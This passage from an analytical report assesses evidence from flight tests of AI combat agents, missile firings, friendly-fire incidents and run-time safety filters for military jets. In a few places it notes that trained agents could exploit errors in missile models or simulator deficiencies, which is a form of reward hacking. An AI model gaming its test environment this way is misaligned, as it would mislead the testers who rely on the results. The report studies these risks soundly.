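Nilsson's slides give the result as "50/50…in May", but not the number of engagements or the rules for deciding who won. Centaur cued the pilot to fire, and the missiles were simulated. An even record against a human in a real jet would still be respectable for an agent that first flew less than five months after the project started in January. It also counts against expecting a BVR agent to repeat the 5–0 score of the AlphaDogfight final.

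The agents changed quickly too. Nilsson describes a weekly cycle in which Helsing trained a new version for three or four days, on about 30 years of simulated flying, and Saab then checked it in a Gripen test environment. By October he was asking how another 150 years of training had changed the score. As with the ACE agents, the result from May doesn't automatically apply to later versions.

Saab emphasises that the Gripen was a standard aircraft, fully certified and free to fly in civil airspace. Felstead (2025), in *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing's Centaur*, explains that the Gripen E keeps software updates of this kind completely separate from the flight control system. A new agent can therefore be installed without changing the software that keeps the jet stable, and a safety pilot could take back control throughout. These safeguards are good reason to think that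 Centaur could not easily make the aircraft unflyable. They do not show whether Centaur would recognise a bad track, which the flight control system does not check.

### A radar that the agent can steer

No AI agent has yet flown the X-62A with a radar on the jet itself. The Air Force asked industry about one in August 2024 and chose RTX's PhantomStrike, an air-cooled radar weighing less than 150 pounds, in December 2025. In August 2026, months after HAVE HEAT, Kohler still listed installing the radar, more computing capacity and a modern data link as the next phase of the jet's upgrade. No flight with the radar has been reported since.

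PhantomStrike is an active electronically scanned array, a radar that steers its beam electronically instead of turning a dish. It can point its beam at one target, search elsewhere and return to the target almost instantly. This makes it close to the instantly turning radar that Ewers and colleagues simulated, but only within the area the antenna covers. The aircraft still has to turn when the target leaves that area.

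The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that the Air Force originally wanted machine learning to process raw radar data and control the radar directly. The software could use the radar's existing modes or experimental ones that a human could not operate. The agent could then act to find out where the enemy is, a behavior that is never rewarded when training gives the agent the enemy's true position.

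It would also make the results harder to check. When an agent receives tracks from conventional software, engineers can compare each track with the target's recorded position and tell whether a mistake began in the track or in the agent's response to it. If one learned system does everything from processing the raw echo to turning the aircraft, engineers cannot make that distinction unless the designers keep an intermediate track. Engineers also cannot compare the system's performance with a human's in a mode that no human can use.

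The request also called for a radar that could operate in an unclassified mode. That should let more researchers work with the jet and perhaps publish some of the sensor data that open research lacks. However, an unclassified mode may differ from what a fighter would use in war. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*, calls the jet a "developmental testing sandbox" that complements VENOM. The jet is well suited to learning how agents use a radar at all, but testers need the VENOM aircraft for evidence about the F-16's own radar.

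### Agents in standard F-16s

VENOM's six F-16s reached Eglin Air Force Base in Florida between April 2024 and April 2025. The main visible change is an automatic throttle, since the pilot controls engine power in a standard F-16. The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026) adds that the new hardware should stop the agent from exceeding its limits. According to Stassis's *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (2026), human pilots flew the modified jet in June 2026 to check that everything worked, and agent-controlled flights began a month later.

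On the first of these flights, a test pilot took off, handed control to the agent and took it back for the landing. DARPA has not reported that the flight included an opponent, a radar track or a simulated shot. The flight showed that an agent could control a standard F-16 through the new kit. The X-62A tests had left this in doubt because that aircraft's control system can imitate a different aircraft. Later flights would still have to test whether the agent could fight using the F-16's sensors.

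James Valpiani, who by then managed DARPA's AIR programme, told Aerospace America that agents on the X-62A had "perfect" information and dealt with simulations instead of live sensors. He said agents in the VENOM aircraft will have the same sensors, communications and weapon flyout models as the rest of the F-16 fleet, and the same gaps in their knowledge as a human pilot. He added that all previous DARPA and Air Force research on AI combat had used some kind of simulation in place of what a pilot really experiences. HAVE HEAT had already flown with a live sensor three months before the interview, though the Air Force announced it only in August.

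Using the fleet's flyout models is better than using a model written for the research programme, because F-16 pilots and their support engineers know the fleet's models and have their own reasons to report problems with them. But the missile is still simulated, so an agent trained against a copy of the same model could exploit the model's errors.

Valpiani described a build-up like the one for new fighter pilots:

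1. The agents begin with basic fighter manoeuvres, which means dogfighting.
2. They fight one against one at growing distances, first within visual range and then beyond it.
3. Two agents fight two opponents, which adds the work of sharing out targets and staying clear of a wingman.
4. Four fight four, a stage at which Valpiani said a new human pilot may need one to two years to become proficient.

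Electronic warfare comes "at some point", and the missiles remain simulated.

The same sensors don't necessarily give an agent the same information as a pilot. In a dogfight, a pilot can look through the canopy and see an opponent well outside the radar's cone. An agent can't do this without cameras. The F-16's standard sensors are therefore least adequate on their own in the first stage of the plan. Testers could have the opponent transmit its position, as in 2023, but that would again give the agent better information than the programme is supposed to allow. DARPA hasn't said which approach it will use.

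At longer range the comparison is fairer, because human pilots also depend on their displays. Matching tracks between aircraft then gets harder as the number of aircraft grows. If two wingmen each track the same four opponents, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to match their lists of tracks, and only one is right. With four wingmen there are 24³, or 13,824, ways to match all the lists. The positions rule out most of them as long as the opponents are far apart and the tracks are good. When the opponents fly close together, two agents may attack the same aircraft and leave another alone, even though each track is quite accurate.

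Using the human syllabus also assumes that each stage prepares the learner for the next. A human who has learned to dogfight brings a general wariness to later stages, and would doubt a contact that suddenly jumped ten kilometres. An agent may not have learned to doubt such a contact if tracks never jumped in its earlier stages. Passing the one-against-one stage with clean data is then weak evidence of how the agent will perform under jamming. Introducing electronic warfare late makes it easier to find the cause of a failure, but the evidence most relevant to combat also comes late.

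DARPA has not yet published results from these fights. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights within visual range as routine for AI, and combat beyond visual range as the next step. Patrick Highland, Valpiani's successor, told Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* that the flights would move from single aircraft to several. One company's AIR contract runs through 2028, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *STR moves forward on DARPA AIR job to develop artificial intelligence* (2025), so full results may take a while.

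After the F-16 flights, DARPA plans to move the agents to an uncrewed combat aircraft. The move changes the airframe and possibly the sensors. Evidence from VENOM will help, but Sun and Tan's results with different jets suggest the new aircraft will need its own checks.

### Real missiles and digital targets

In July 2026 a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet made by the American company Anduril, fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert. The AIM-120 is the standard American radar-guided missile for long-range air combat. Stassis reported that the missile was inert, which normally means it had no explosive warhead, and that the target was digital. In November General Atomics' YFQ-42A also fired an AIM-120 at a digital target, from an internal weapons bay, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026). The Air Force had awarded production contracts for both aircraft in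 June, before either had fired a missile.

A digital target is a set of positions and speeds in a computer. An AIM-120 missile normally starts with the target's position from the launching aircraft and can receive updates in flight. Near the target, it switches on its own radar to finish the attack. Software can supply all the target data the missile needs early in its flight, but a digital target gives the missile's radar nothing to detect.

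Such a firing first tests whether the missile separates cleanly from the aircraft, since disturbed air can push it back towards the wing or fuselage. An open weapons bay disturbs the air further, so the YFQ-42A's launch was more than a repeat of the YFQ-44A's. The Air Force prepared for both launches by flying with inert missiles attached to see how the aircraft handled. It also checked the data link between aircraft and weapon. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) quotes the Air Force as saying that these earlier flights made sure the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely.

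A launch also yields data for checking the weapon model. General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said the July firing let the Air Force compare its "digital integration models" with actual data. For example, one instrumented launch from the right speed, height and distance could show which of the two steering rules simulated by Sun and Tan gives the more realistic flight time.

One launch tests the missile model under only one set of conditions, though. A model that matches a shot from high altitude at a steady target may be wrong about a shot fired from low altitude, in a hard turn, at a target that dives away. Agents look for conditions at the limits of the model, where programmes seldom fire expensive missiles. Because the target is digital, the shot also provides no data for checking the model's predictions of how often the missile's own radar finds its target or loses it to a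 decoy.

Neither firing tested an agent's judgement of a track, because the target's data came from software and there was no real aircraft for a sensor to miss or misidentify. The Air Force's announcements also don't identify the software flying the jets, so it isn't clear that a trained agent helped set up the shots.

The Air Force has tested tactical software for these aircraft on other flights. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad instructions, which its software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. On 26 October Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several CCAs in formation and practised beyond-visual-range tactics. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* says Shield AI didn't give the number or type of aircraft, but *FQ-44A Fury*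 (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) identifies them as two Anduril aircraft. No account makes clear whether the aircraft tracked a real opponent. The tactics and the missile have therefore both been flown on real aircraft, but on separate flights.

### Real missiles and physical targets

In December 2025, Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet that Boeing developed there, launched an AIM-120 missile at a physical target over the Woomera range in South Australia. It destroyed the target, a jet-powered Phoenix drone. Boeing (2025) called this the first time an autonomous aircraft had completed an air-to-air engagement with that missile.

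Two crewed aircraft helped the MQ-28 make its missile shot, according to Air Data News' *Australia’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat conducts first autonomous air-to-air missile shot*. An F/A-18F fighter identified and tracked the target drone, then shared the data with the other aircraft. The MQ-28 moved into position, the crew of an E-7A radar aircraft authorised the shot, and the MQ-28 released the missile.

This tested much more than a digital target could, because the track came from a real sensor looking at a real object, crossed a real data link, and was accurate enough for the missile to reach its target. A large error in timing or in converting positions between the aircraft would probably have caused a miss. The test is therefore good evidence that one aircraft can shoot using another's track, at least against a single target on a quiet range.

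But the trained crew of the F/A-18F identified the target. The MQ-28 received a track that they had already accepted, so its software did not have to determine whether the drone was an enemy, a friend or a false echo. The drone was flown over a test range as a target. Moon's *Ghost Bat hits target in live fire* includes a photograph of an inert version of the missile being loaded onto an MQ-28 during the trial. If that type of missile hit the drone, it struck it directly, which would be evidence of good missile guidance but not of the software's ability to identify targets.

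Days earlier the Turkish company Baykar had conducted a similar test, in which its Kizilelma shot down an aerial target with a radar-guided missile. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA to Receive Raytheon’s PhantomStrike Radar* (2025) describes the Turkish and Australian tests together as using both onboard and offboard sensors. Since the MQ-28 relied on the F/A-18F, the Kizilelma probably found its target with its own sensors. That would make it the most complete test of the chain so far, with a real target, sensor, track and missile in one flight. But an aircraft can follow a track and fire on command with conventional software, so the test would be evidence about AI only if a trained agent had made some of the decisions.

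### The human decision to fire

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon. It also quotes White as saying that the aircraft can carry out the weapon sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the human makes the decision and the aircraft then performs the steps. Boeing uses "autonomous" in much the same way to describe the MQ-28's shot, which the E-7A's crew had to approve. On the Gripen, Centaur signalled to the pilot when to fire, and the pilot's choice set off only a simulated missile.

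How much protection the rule gives depends on what the human knows. Beyond visual range, the operator has to judge the target from a display. Suppose one in a hundred tracks labelled hostile is really a friendly or civilian aircraft. If the operator can check each track against another sensor and catches nine mistakes out of ten, about one approved shot in a thousand goes to the wrong aircraft. The rate stays near one in a hundred if the display shows only the track that the agent is using, because the operator then has little means of catching mistakes.

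The Australian test was at the safer end of this range. The E-7A is a flying radar station, and the F/A-18F had also identified the target drone, so the crew who approved the shot did not have to rely on the MQ-28's sensors alone. If a CCA were far ahead of its crewed partner and had the only radar that could see the target, its operator would have much less independent information about the target.

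If jamming cuts the link, the operator can't authorise a shot and an aircraft that obeys the rule holds its fire, which is safe but may lose the fight. If jamming corrupts the track but leaves the link working, the operator sees a normal display and may approve a missile against the wrong target. The firings so far have tested whether the aircraft obeys a human command, in conditions where the human had no reason to doubt the track.

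## The record of automated combat systems already in service

For decades, air-defence crews have had to decide in wartime whether a track on a display is an enemy, and official investigators have examined several of their mistakes. Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and an American cruiser shot down a fighter from its own carrier group in 2024. Programmers wrote the rules in these air-defence systems by hand, and humans could stop a shot, but the systems worked with real radars, real radio links and crowded skies. No AI-flown fighter is publicly known to have faced those conditions in a fight. When testing the F-35, the Pentagon had a related problem of deciding how far to trust simulated combat.

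### Patriot in Iraq

Patriot is an American ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it was used against ballistic missiles, though crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and hit at least eight. They also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people.

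The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, which happened as follows:

1. Before the flight, the ground crew checked the jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which answers coded radio challenges, and it passed. The system then developed a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.
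2. On 22 March 2003 the Tornado came back from Iraq and began descending towards its base in Kuwait, at the published speed and height for returning aircraft.
3. A Patriot battery tracked it. The battery's computer compared the track with stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles. Programmers had drawn these from many missiles used around the world, so they were very broad, and the descending Tornado met them.
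4. The battery sent a challenge in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, and received no reply. It didn't have the codes for Mode 1, a simpler form that all coalition aircraft used.
5. The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

The crew had followed their rules of engagement. The inquiry criticised those rules, the broad criteria and the training, which taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew had trained against generic threats but not in recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

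The crew also had little information to check the symbol against. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that with a wider picture of the airspace, they would probably have recognised a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit an F/A-18C returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and its public summary doesn't describe this shootdown step by step. The summary does mention that one aircraft was misclassified as an anti-radiation missile and another as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was the one misclassified as an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 was presumably the other. In a third incident,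 a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* adds that the battery had been tracking the pilot's aircraft by mistake.

The Board found that Mode 4 identification friend or foe (IFF) had "performed very poorly". Many training exercises had already shown this, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign. If IFF had failed on only one sortie in a hundred, 410 friendly flights would have sent no reply, compared with nine ballistic missiles. A missing reply is therefore weak evidence that a track is a missile. It would be strong evidence only if friendly aircraft almost always replied, and the exercises had given the military good reason to doubt that.

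Testing could easily have missed the full combination of failures. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, so a realistic peacetime trial with 1,000 friendly sorties would have had only about a 5% chance of producing even one, with every fault present. The exercises did expose one of the failures, the unreliable IFF. Testers can find a weak component long before they see the rare combination that kills someone, but this helps only if somebody acts on what they find.

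**Operator trust.** The Board called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" and thought it suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every ballistic missile the batteries engaged. The Board therefore recommended giving operators more oversight and control, along with changes to the software, displays and training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had weakened. More control would not have helped such a crew much unless they also had a reason to doubt the symbol on their display and another source to check it against.

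Patriot testing also changed. In 2005 the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) wrote that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulators connected to the real equipment, with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. According to DOT&E's *FY 2023 Annual Report* (2024), testers now feed simulated targets into live batteries and combine missile, cyber and electronic attacks. This puts the real software and crew under a load that no live exercise could produce. But a test would reproduce the conditions of the Tornado shootdown only if testers included a friendly aircraft with a transponder that isn't working and a battery with missing codes.

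### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the Harry S. Truman carrier group in the Red Sea, during fighting with Houthi forces in Yemen. Early on 22 December it mistook two F/A-18s for cruise missiles and fired at them, according to Militarnyi's *Fighter Jets Mistaken for Missiles*. It shot down one and narrowly missed the other, but nobody died.

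The Navy released its investigation report a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a rapid series of mistakes that night, after a long pattern of rushed training and equipment failures.

The ship's IFF had several faults at once. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* lists out-of-date IFF video, missing displays for Mode 5 (the newer encrypted form) and tracks that spiralled. IFF information also failed to match up with the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that combines radar data from ships and aircraft. Link 16, the data link the group used to share positions, had dropped out many times before the shooting.

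A friendly aircraft with a working transponder can still look unidentified if the ship receives its reply but the software attaches that reply to the wrong track or to none. A pilot who checks the transponder before or during the flight would find nothing wrong. After reviewing the British inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended a test challenge after take-off and a better cockpit warning for the Tornado. Neither would necessarily catch this fault, because it is in the ship.

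The people on watch did not clearly understand which identification functions were working. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch changed while the jets were returning, and that the new team didn't know about the IFF malfunction. The cruiser had rejoined the group only three days earlier and had taken no part in planning that night's strike, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Its crew had therefore had little practice with the aircraft they were protecting.

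The investigators still put most of the blame on the captain. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that they called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found it wrong on the "totality of information" available to the crew. They also criticised over-reliance on the ship's technology. In its own summary, the U.S. Navy emphasises poor cohesion across the group, too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people did not challenge a bad decision firmly enough.

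The Patriot crew lacked the information that could have corrected the computer, but the Gettysburg's crew had enough and still fired. Both cases show the risk of relying on human approval to catch an agent's mistakes. An operator who catches nine out of ten wrong tracks in a trial may catch fewer when one fault affects several tracks at once. On the Gettysburg, two friendly jets looked hostile to the same poorly informed team on the same night, so the second mistake was far more likely once the first had happened.

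### The F-35's simulator

Before the Pentagon approves full-rate production of a fighter, it has to run operational tests, in which military crews fly realistic missions. It could not stage the hardest F-35 missions in the air because test ranges lacked some modern enemy systems and could not reproduce the others in realistic numbers. In its 2020 report, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, called a simulator the only adequate way to evaluate the aircraft short of combat with a major power.

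The Joint Simulation Environment is an F-35 simulator that pilots fly from cockpits on the ground. It runs the aircraft's own mission software with models of weapons and modern threats, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO. The software that interprets sensor data is therefore close to the software on the real aircraft, but the signals it receives are computer-generated.

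The Pentagon planned to have the F-35 simulator ready by the end of 2017. In 2020 DOT&E expected the trials in the second half of 2021, which was two years too early. According to DOT&E's report for 2023, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, officials accredited the simulator "with limitations" on 1 September of that year, nearly six years late. It had 65 known deficiencies, including some in its models of the F-35, the battlespace and the threats. DOT&E reviewed the workarounds and let the trials go ahead.

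The pilots had completed all 64 simulator trials by 21 September, Breaking Defense (2023) reported. Manufacturers had already built more than 900 F-35s by then. The table shows how the trials fitted into the whole test.

| Part of the F-35's operational test | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Missions flown in the open air | 89 |
| Live weapon events | 75 |
| Simulated defence against aircraft | 11 |
| Simulated defence against cruise missiles | 22 |
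| Simulated attack missions against air and ground threats | 31 |

The simulator supplied 64 of the 153 missions, or 42%. DOT&E's director, Schmidt (2024), told Congress that the testing as a whole was adequate to evaluate the F-35's overall mission capability. The testing could have been adequate even if the aircraft had done badly. The results are classified. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, obtained a redacted copy of the report with the overall conclusions blacked out. The public therefore can't tell how well the F-35 performed, or how closely its simulated missions matched its real ones.

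The parts that remain legible show why the live events mattered. POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* quotes DOT&E as finding that the gun could not hit its targets because of design and installation problems. A simulated gun shoots straight unless someone programs it not to. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, pointing the nose at the opponent was enough to score a hit. POGO also quotes a finding that every F-35A sortie in the tests used an aircraft that did not meet its stealth standard. A simulated F-35 is as hard to detect as its programmers make it. If they used the design value, the simulated jet would have been stealthier than the real ones tested. The value they used is not public.

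DOT&E warned in 2020 that the simulator could mislead decision-makers without data from instrumented flights. Such data are scarcest for electronic warfare. Schmidt told Congress that the limits of American test facilities had significantly narrowed the assessment of the F-15's new electronic warfare system, and that they affect all such systems. Testers most need simulation for the threats they can't stage, but they also have the least real data on those threats to check it against.

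Accreditation also applies to only one version of the aircraft. The simulator needs a new F-35 model to match the next software release, and engineers began integrating one in August 2024. DOT&E expected them to finish accreditation in fiscal 2026, but a year later its *F-35 Lightning II* put the date at fiscal 2027. The release itself was supposed to take three rounds of software but had needed at least thirteen. In fiscal 2025 testers filed 17 deficiency reports against it, many about functions that had worked in earlier versions.

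This pace is hard to reconcile with that of a developer like Helsing, which was training a new version of its Centaur agent every week. In principle, a new agent doesn't require a new simulator, because the aircraft and the threats stay the same. An already checked simulator would be valuable for comparing successive agents. But the Pentagon accredited this one for human pilots flying tactics they might use in war. An agent in training would try many things that no pilot would, and could find and exploit some of the 65 deficiencies.

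### How far the comparison holds

The failures on the Gettysburg and around the Patriot battery began before anyone decided to fire. A transponder lost power, codes were missing, a data link dropped out and replies were not matched to tracks. An agent that relied on the same equipment would receive the same errors, however it had learned to fly or fight. These cases are therefore good evidence of what can go wrong with an agent's inputs.

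These cases are much weaker evidence about what the agent would do next. Patriot's computer applied criteria that people had written, and both crews could overrule the machine. A learned agent may react to a missing IFF reply differently from both the computer and the crews. Because investigators examine disasters rather than uneventful operations, the cases show how such failures happen but not how often, apart from the rough figure for Patriot.

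A learned agent would arguably have done better. The Tornado was descending towards a friendly base at the published speed and height. Patriot's broad criteria did not treat this as evidence against a missile, but a network trained on many returning aircraft could learn to do so. Training could also teach an agent when to wait, by rewarding it for using the available time instead of firing early. The British inquiry thought a delay would probably have saved the Tornado. A known fault would not be lost at a change of watch, provided that the agent receives it as an input, and an agent can be trained on far more false alarms than any crew could practise on.

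All of this depends on the training data. If every friendly aircraft in the simulation has a working transponder, the agent will learn to treat a silent aircraft as an enemy, and it may apply that rule more rigidly than a person would. The Patriot crew's training had nearly the same gap. Handling a case like the Tornado's also does not require machine learning, since the inquiry proposed narrowing the handwritten criteria to missiles that Iraq was known to have.

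Handwritten rules are easier to examine after an accident than a neural network. The Cove, an Australian Army website, concludes from the Tornado case that automatic systems work within the parameters people give them. The British investigators could read those parameters, see that they were too broad and say what to change. In a neural network, the equivalent of those parameters is spread over many numerical weights, none of which alone means "anti-radiation missile". The developers of the small interceptor drone, for instance, did not establish why it swung its rudder back and forth.

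Even so, the difference is smaller than it appears. The Defense Science Board wrote that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the Patriot incidents, even though people had written the software. A learned agent's decisions can also be easier to investigate than a crew's, which can't be rerun. If the aircraft records everything the agent receives, along with any internal memory, investigators can replay the same moment and change one input at a time. For example, they could add an IFF reply, or move the track by 300 metres, and see whether the agent still proposes to fire.

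Such a replay identifies the inputs that mattered in one case, but not the other situations that would produce the same mistake, which engineers need to know before they let the aircraft fly again. Retraining an agent is also less predictable than narrowing a written criterion, which changes a known set of classifications. Retraining can alter the agent's behaviour in situations unrelated to the accident. The F-35's updates broke working functions even though engineers could read every line of the code. After retraining an agent, engineers would have to look for such damage almost entirely by testing.

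## Safety limits enforced in flight, and their dependence on sensors

It would take far too long to fly each retrained agent often enough to be confident that it still stays above an altitude floor. Run-time assurance avoids this problem by using a small program to override the agent's unsafe commands. Engineers can analyse that program instead of the agent. If the program works, the aircraft stays within its limits whatever the agent commands.

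*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes several designs for run-time assurance. A switching system replaces the agent's command with a planned safety manoeuvre and later hands control back. A filtering system changes the command only as much as safety requires. A latched system keeps control until specified conditions are met. The X-62A's safety trips are a switching system that hands the jet to the safety pilot.

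Military jets already use the same idea to protect human pilots. As Singletary and colleagues explain, an automatic ground collision avoidance system compares the jet's path with the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It responds the same way whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted, and in principle it would do so if the pilot were a neural network.

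### One step of a collision-avoidance filter

Many filters use a control barrier function to keep the safety function *h*(*x*), introduced earlier, at or above zero. They allow only commands *u* that satisfy

*ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −*α*(*h*(*x*))

Here *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes, and *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. The safety margin *h* may shrink, but the maximum rate allowed falls as *h* gets smaller and reaches zero when *h* does, so an aircraft that starts safe stays safe. The function *h* is a control barrier function only if every safe state has at least one command that meets the condition. The filter picks the permitted command closest to the agent's original command.

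Suppose a jet is closing from behind on another that flies straight at a steady speed. The gap *d* is 5,000 feet, the closing speed *v* is 300 feet per second, and the jets must stay at least 1,000 feet apart. Then *h* = *d* − 1000 = 4,000. Let *α*(*h*) = 0.1*h*.

The throttle and airbrakes change the closing speed, but they don't change the gap directly, so *ḣ* doesn't depend on the command. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* describes a standard remedy, which is to apply the condition to an extended function:

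*h*ₑ = *ḣ* + *α*(*h*) = −*v* + 0.1(*d* − 1000)

1. With these numbers, *h*ₑ = −300 + 400 = 100, so the jet is still safe.
2. If the jet reduces its closing speed by *b* feet per second every second, *h*ₑ changes at a rate of *b* − 0.1*v* = *b* − 30.
3. The condition requires *b* − 30 ≥ −0.1 × 100, so *b* must be at least 20.
4. If the agent asks for 5, the filter commands 20, which is about 0.6 g of braking. If the agent asks for 25, the filter leaves the command alone.

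A real jet is harder to control than this, because it has to roll before it can turn. The same paper shows that *h* must be constructed carefully for the filter to use acceleration, pitch and roll together. Its formal guarantee doesn't cover limits on how hard the aircraft can turn or brake. The researchers tuned their controllers to keep the commands reasonable in simulation.

### The Guardrails flights

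Singletary and colleagues dealt with those limits by building their system, Guardrails, around a backup manoeuvre that the jet can actually fly. The backup is a level turn of up to 180 degrees. Guardrails repeatedly predicts what would happen if the jet began this turn now, and finds the smallest safety margin along the predicted path. It then blends two commands:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command

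The weight *λ* is close to 0 when the margin is large and reaches 1 at the limit. The prediction matters because a fast jet needs a lot of room to turn. At 800 feet per second, a level 4 g turn has a radius of about 5,100 feet, so a jet heading straight for a geofence (a boundary drawn on the map) has to start turning almost a mile before it.

The team flew Guardrails on the X-62A in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024 and completed all 14 test points. A human pilot flew the jet and deliberately tried to break the limits. The pilot pulled for far more than the permitted 4 g, tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and dive below a floor of 18,700 feet, and banked towards the geofence while Guardrails held the jet parallel to it. In one test the pilot kept trying for ten minutes. The jet never crossed the altitude limits or the geofence.

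The jet exceeded the load limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails had capped the commanded load at 4 g. Its model of the aircraft predicted that the measured load would never overshoot the command, but the real controls responded in a more complicated way. The excess was small, and the team could remove it with a little extra margin, but it shows that the mathematical guarantee applies to the aircraft only as far as the model is accurate. The jet also bounced gently up and down near the altitude limits when the pilot kept pushing against them, and it lost speed rapidly in some tests.

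These flights are the best public evidence that a formally designed limit can work on a real fighter. The artificial floor was also sensible, since a failure at 18,700 feet would have left plenty of room to recover.

Because a human pilot gave the commands, the evidence is slightly weaker for agents. An agent can reverse its commands many times a second, which would bring out the control behaviour that the simple model leaves out, even though in theory it makes no difference who gives the commands. A natural next test would use an agent trained to break the limits.

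A larger gap is that none of the 14 test points involved another aircraft. Singletary and colleagues left collision avoidance to future work, which would need an evasive backup manoeuvre and a measurement of the distance between the aircraft. They suggest that Guardrails would let developers test new algorithms "without additional safety risks". The flights give that claim some support for altitude, load and geofence limits, but did not test it for separation from other aircraft.

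### Layers of protection around an agent

Hobbs and colleagues examined the collision problem through a hypothetical flight test, Have Leash, before anyone built the system. In it, a neural network steers one jet into formation with a second, crewed jet. A filter prevents collisions and keeps the first jet inside a geofence. The test aircraft's own safety trips add another layer of protection, and a safety pilot is the last layer.

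The researchers used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding harmful interactions between parts as well as broken parts. They traced each signal through the system and asked what would happen if it were wrong, missing, too early or too late. They listed loss of GPS, communications and sensing among the common causes, and found that any of these could make the jet violate its minimum separation.

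The filter uses position reports transmitted by the lead aircraft to calculate separation. In the design, the neural network, the safety trips and the safety pilot receive the same reports. Although the filter's calculations are independent of the network's, a wrong report could therefore cause errors in both at once.

Hobbs and colleagues propose that the lead aircraft monitor its sensors, test whether each value is reasonable and mark bad values as invalid. They also propose that the following aircraft test the values again and switch to a contingency plan if they are too uncertain. These are good precautions between friendly aircraft, but they rely partly on the other aircraft reporting errors in its own position data, which an enemy won't do.

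Unlike the software, the safety pilot can see the other jet through the canopy. The test would take place by day, in clear weather and without an adversary. Within 500 feet, the following jet should stay no higher than the leader so that the safety pilot can keep the leader in sight. However, developers build this rule into the agent's training only as a preference, and the filter doesn't enforce it. In Have Raider, an earlier flight test on the same aircraft, an automatic system for avoiding other aircraft recorded when it would have acted but did not intervene. The safety pilot was mainly responsible for keeping the jets apart.

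An uncrewed jet has no pilot aboard to watch for other aircraft. After an AI agent flew the XQ-58A for three hours on 25 July 2023, the U.S. Air Force said the flight had proved out a "multi-layer safety framework", but did not describe the layers. The flight is evidence that the Air Force was willing to rely on a substitute for an onboard safety pilot over a test range. Outsiders can't tell whether any layer relied on data about the positions of other aircraft.

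HAVE HOLIDAYS, the April 2026 project on the X-62A, may have gone further than Guardrails, because the jet carried both the "enhanced safety rules" that Kohler mentions and a third-party agent. A photo caption in Kohler's account dates one completed mission to 29 April. The Air Force hasn't published the rules, the results or the number of attempted violations. It also hasn't said whether the agent was flying when the team tested the rules. Until it does, the Guardrails flights remain more informative.

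### When the measured distance is wrong

The filter in the worked example needs the true gap and closing speed. Van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* that most work on barrier functions assumes the true state is always available. A fighter, however, gets another aircraft's state from a sensor track.

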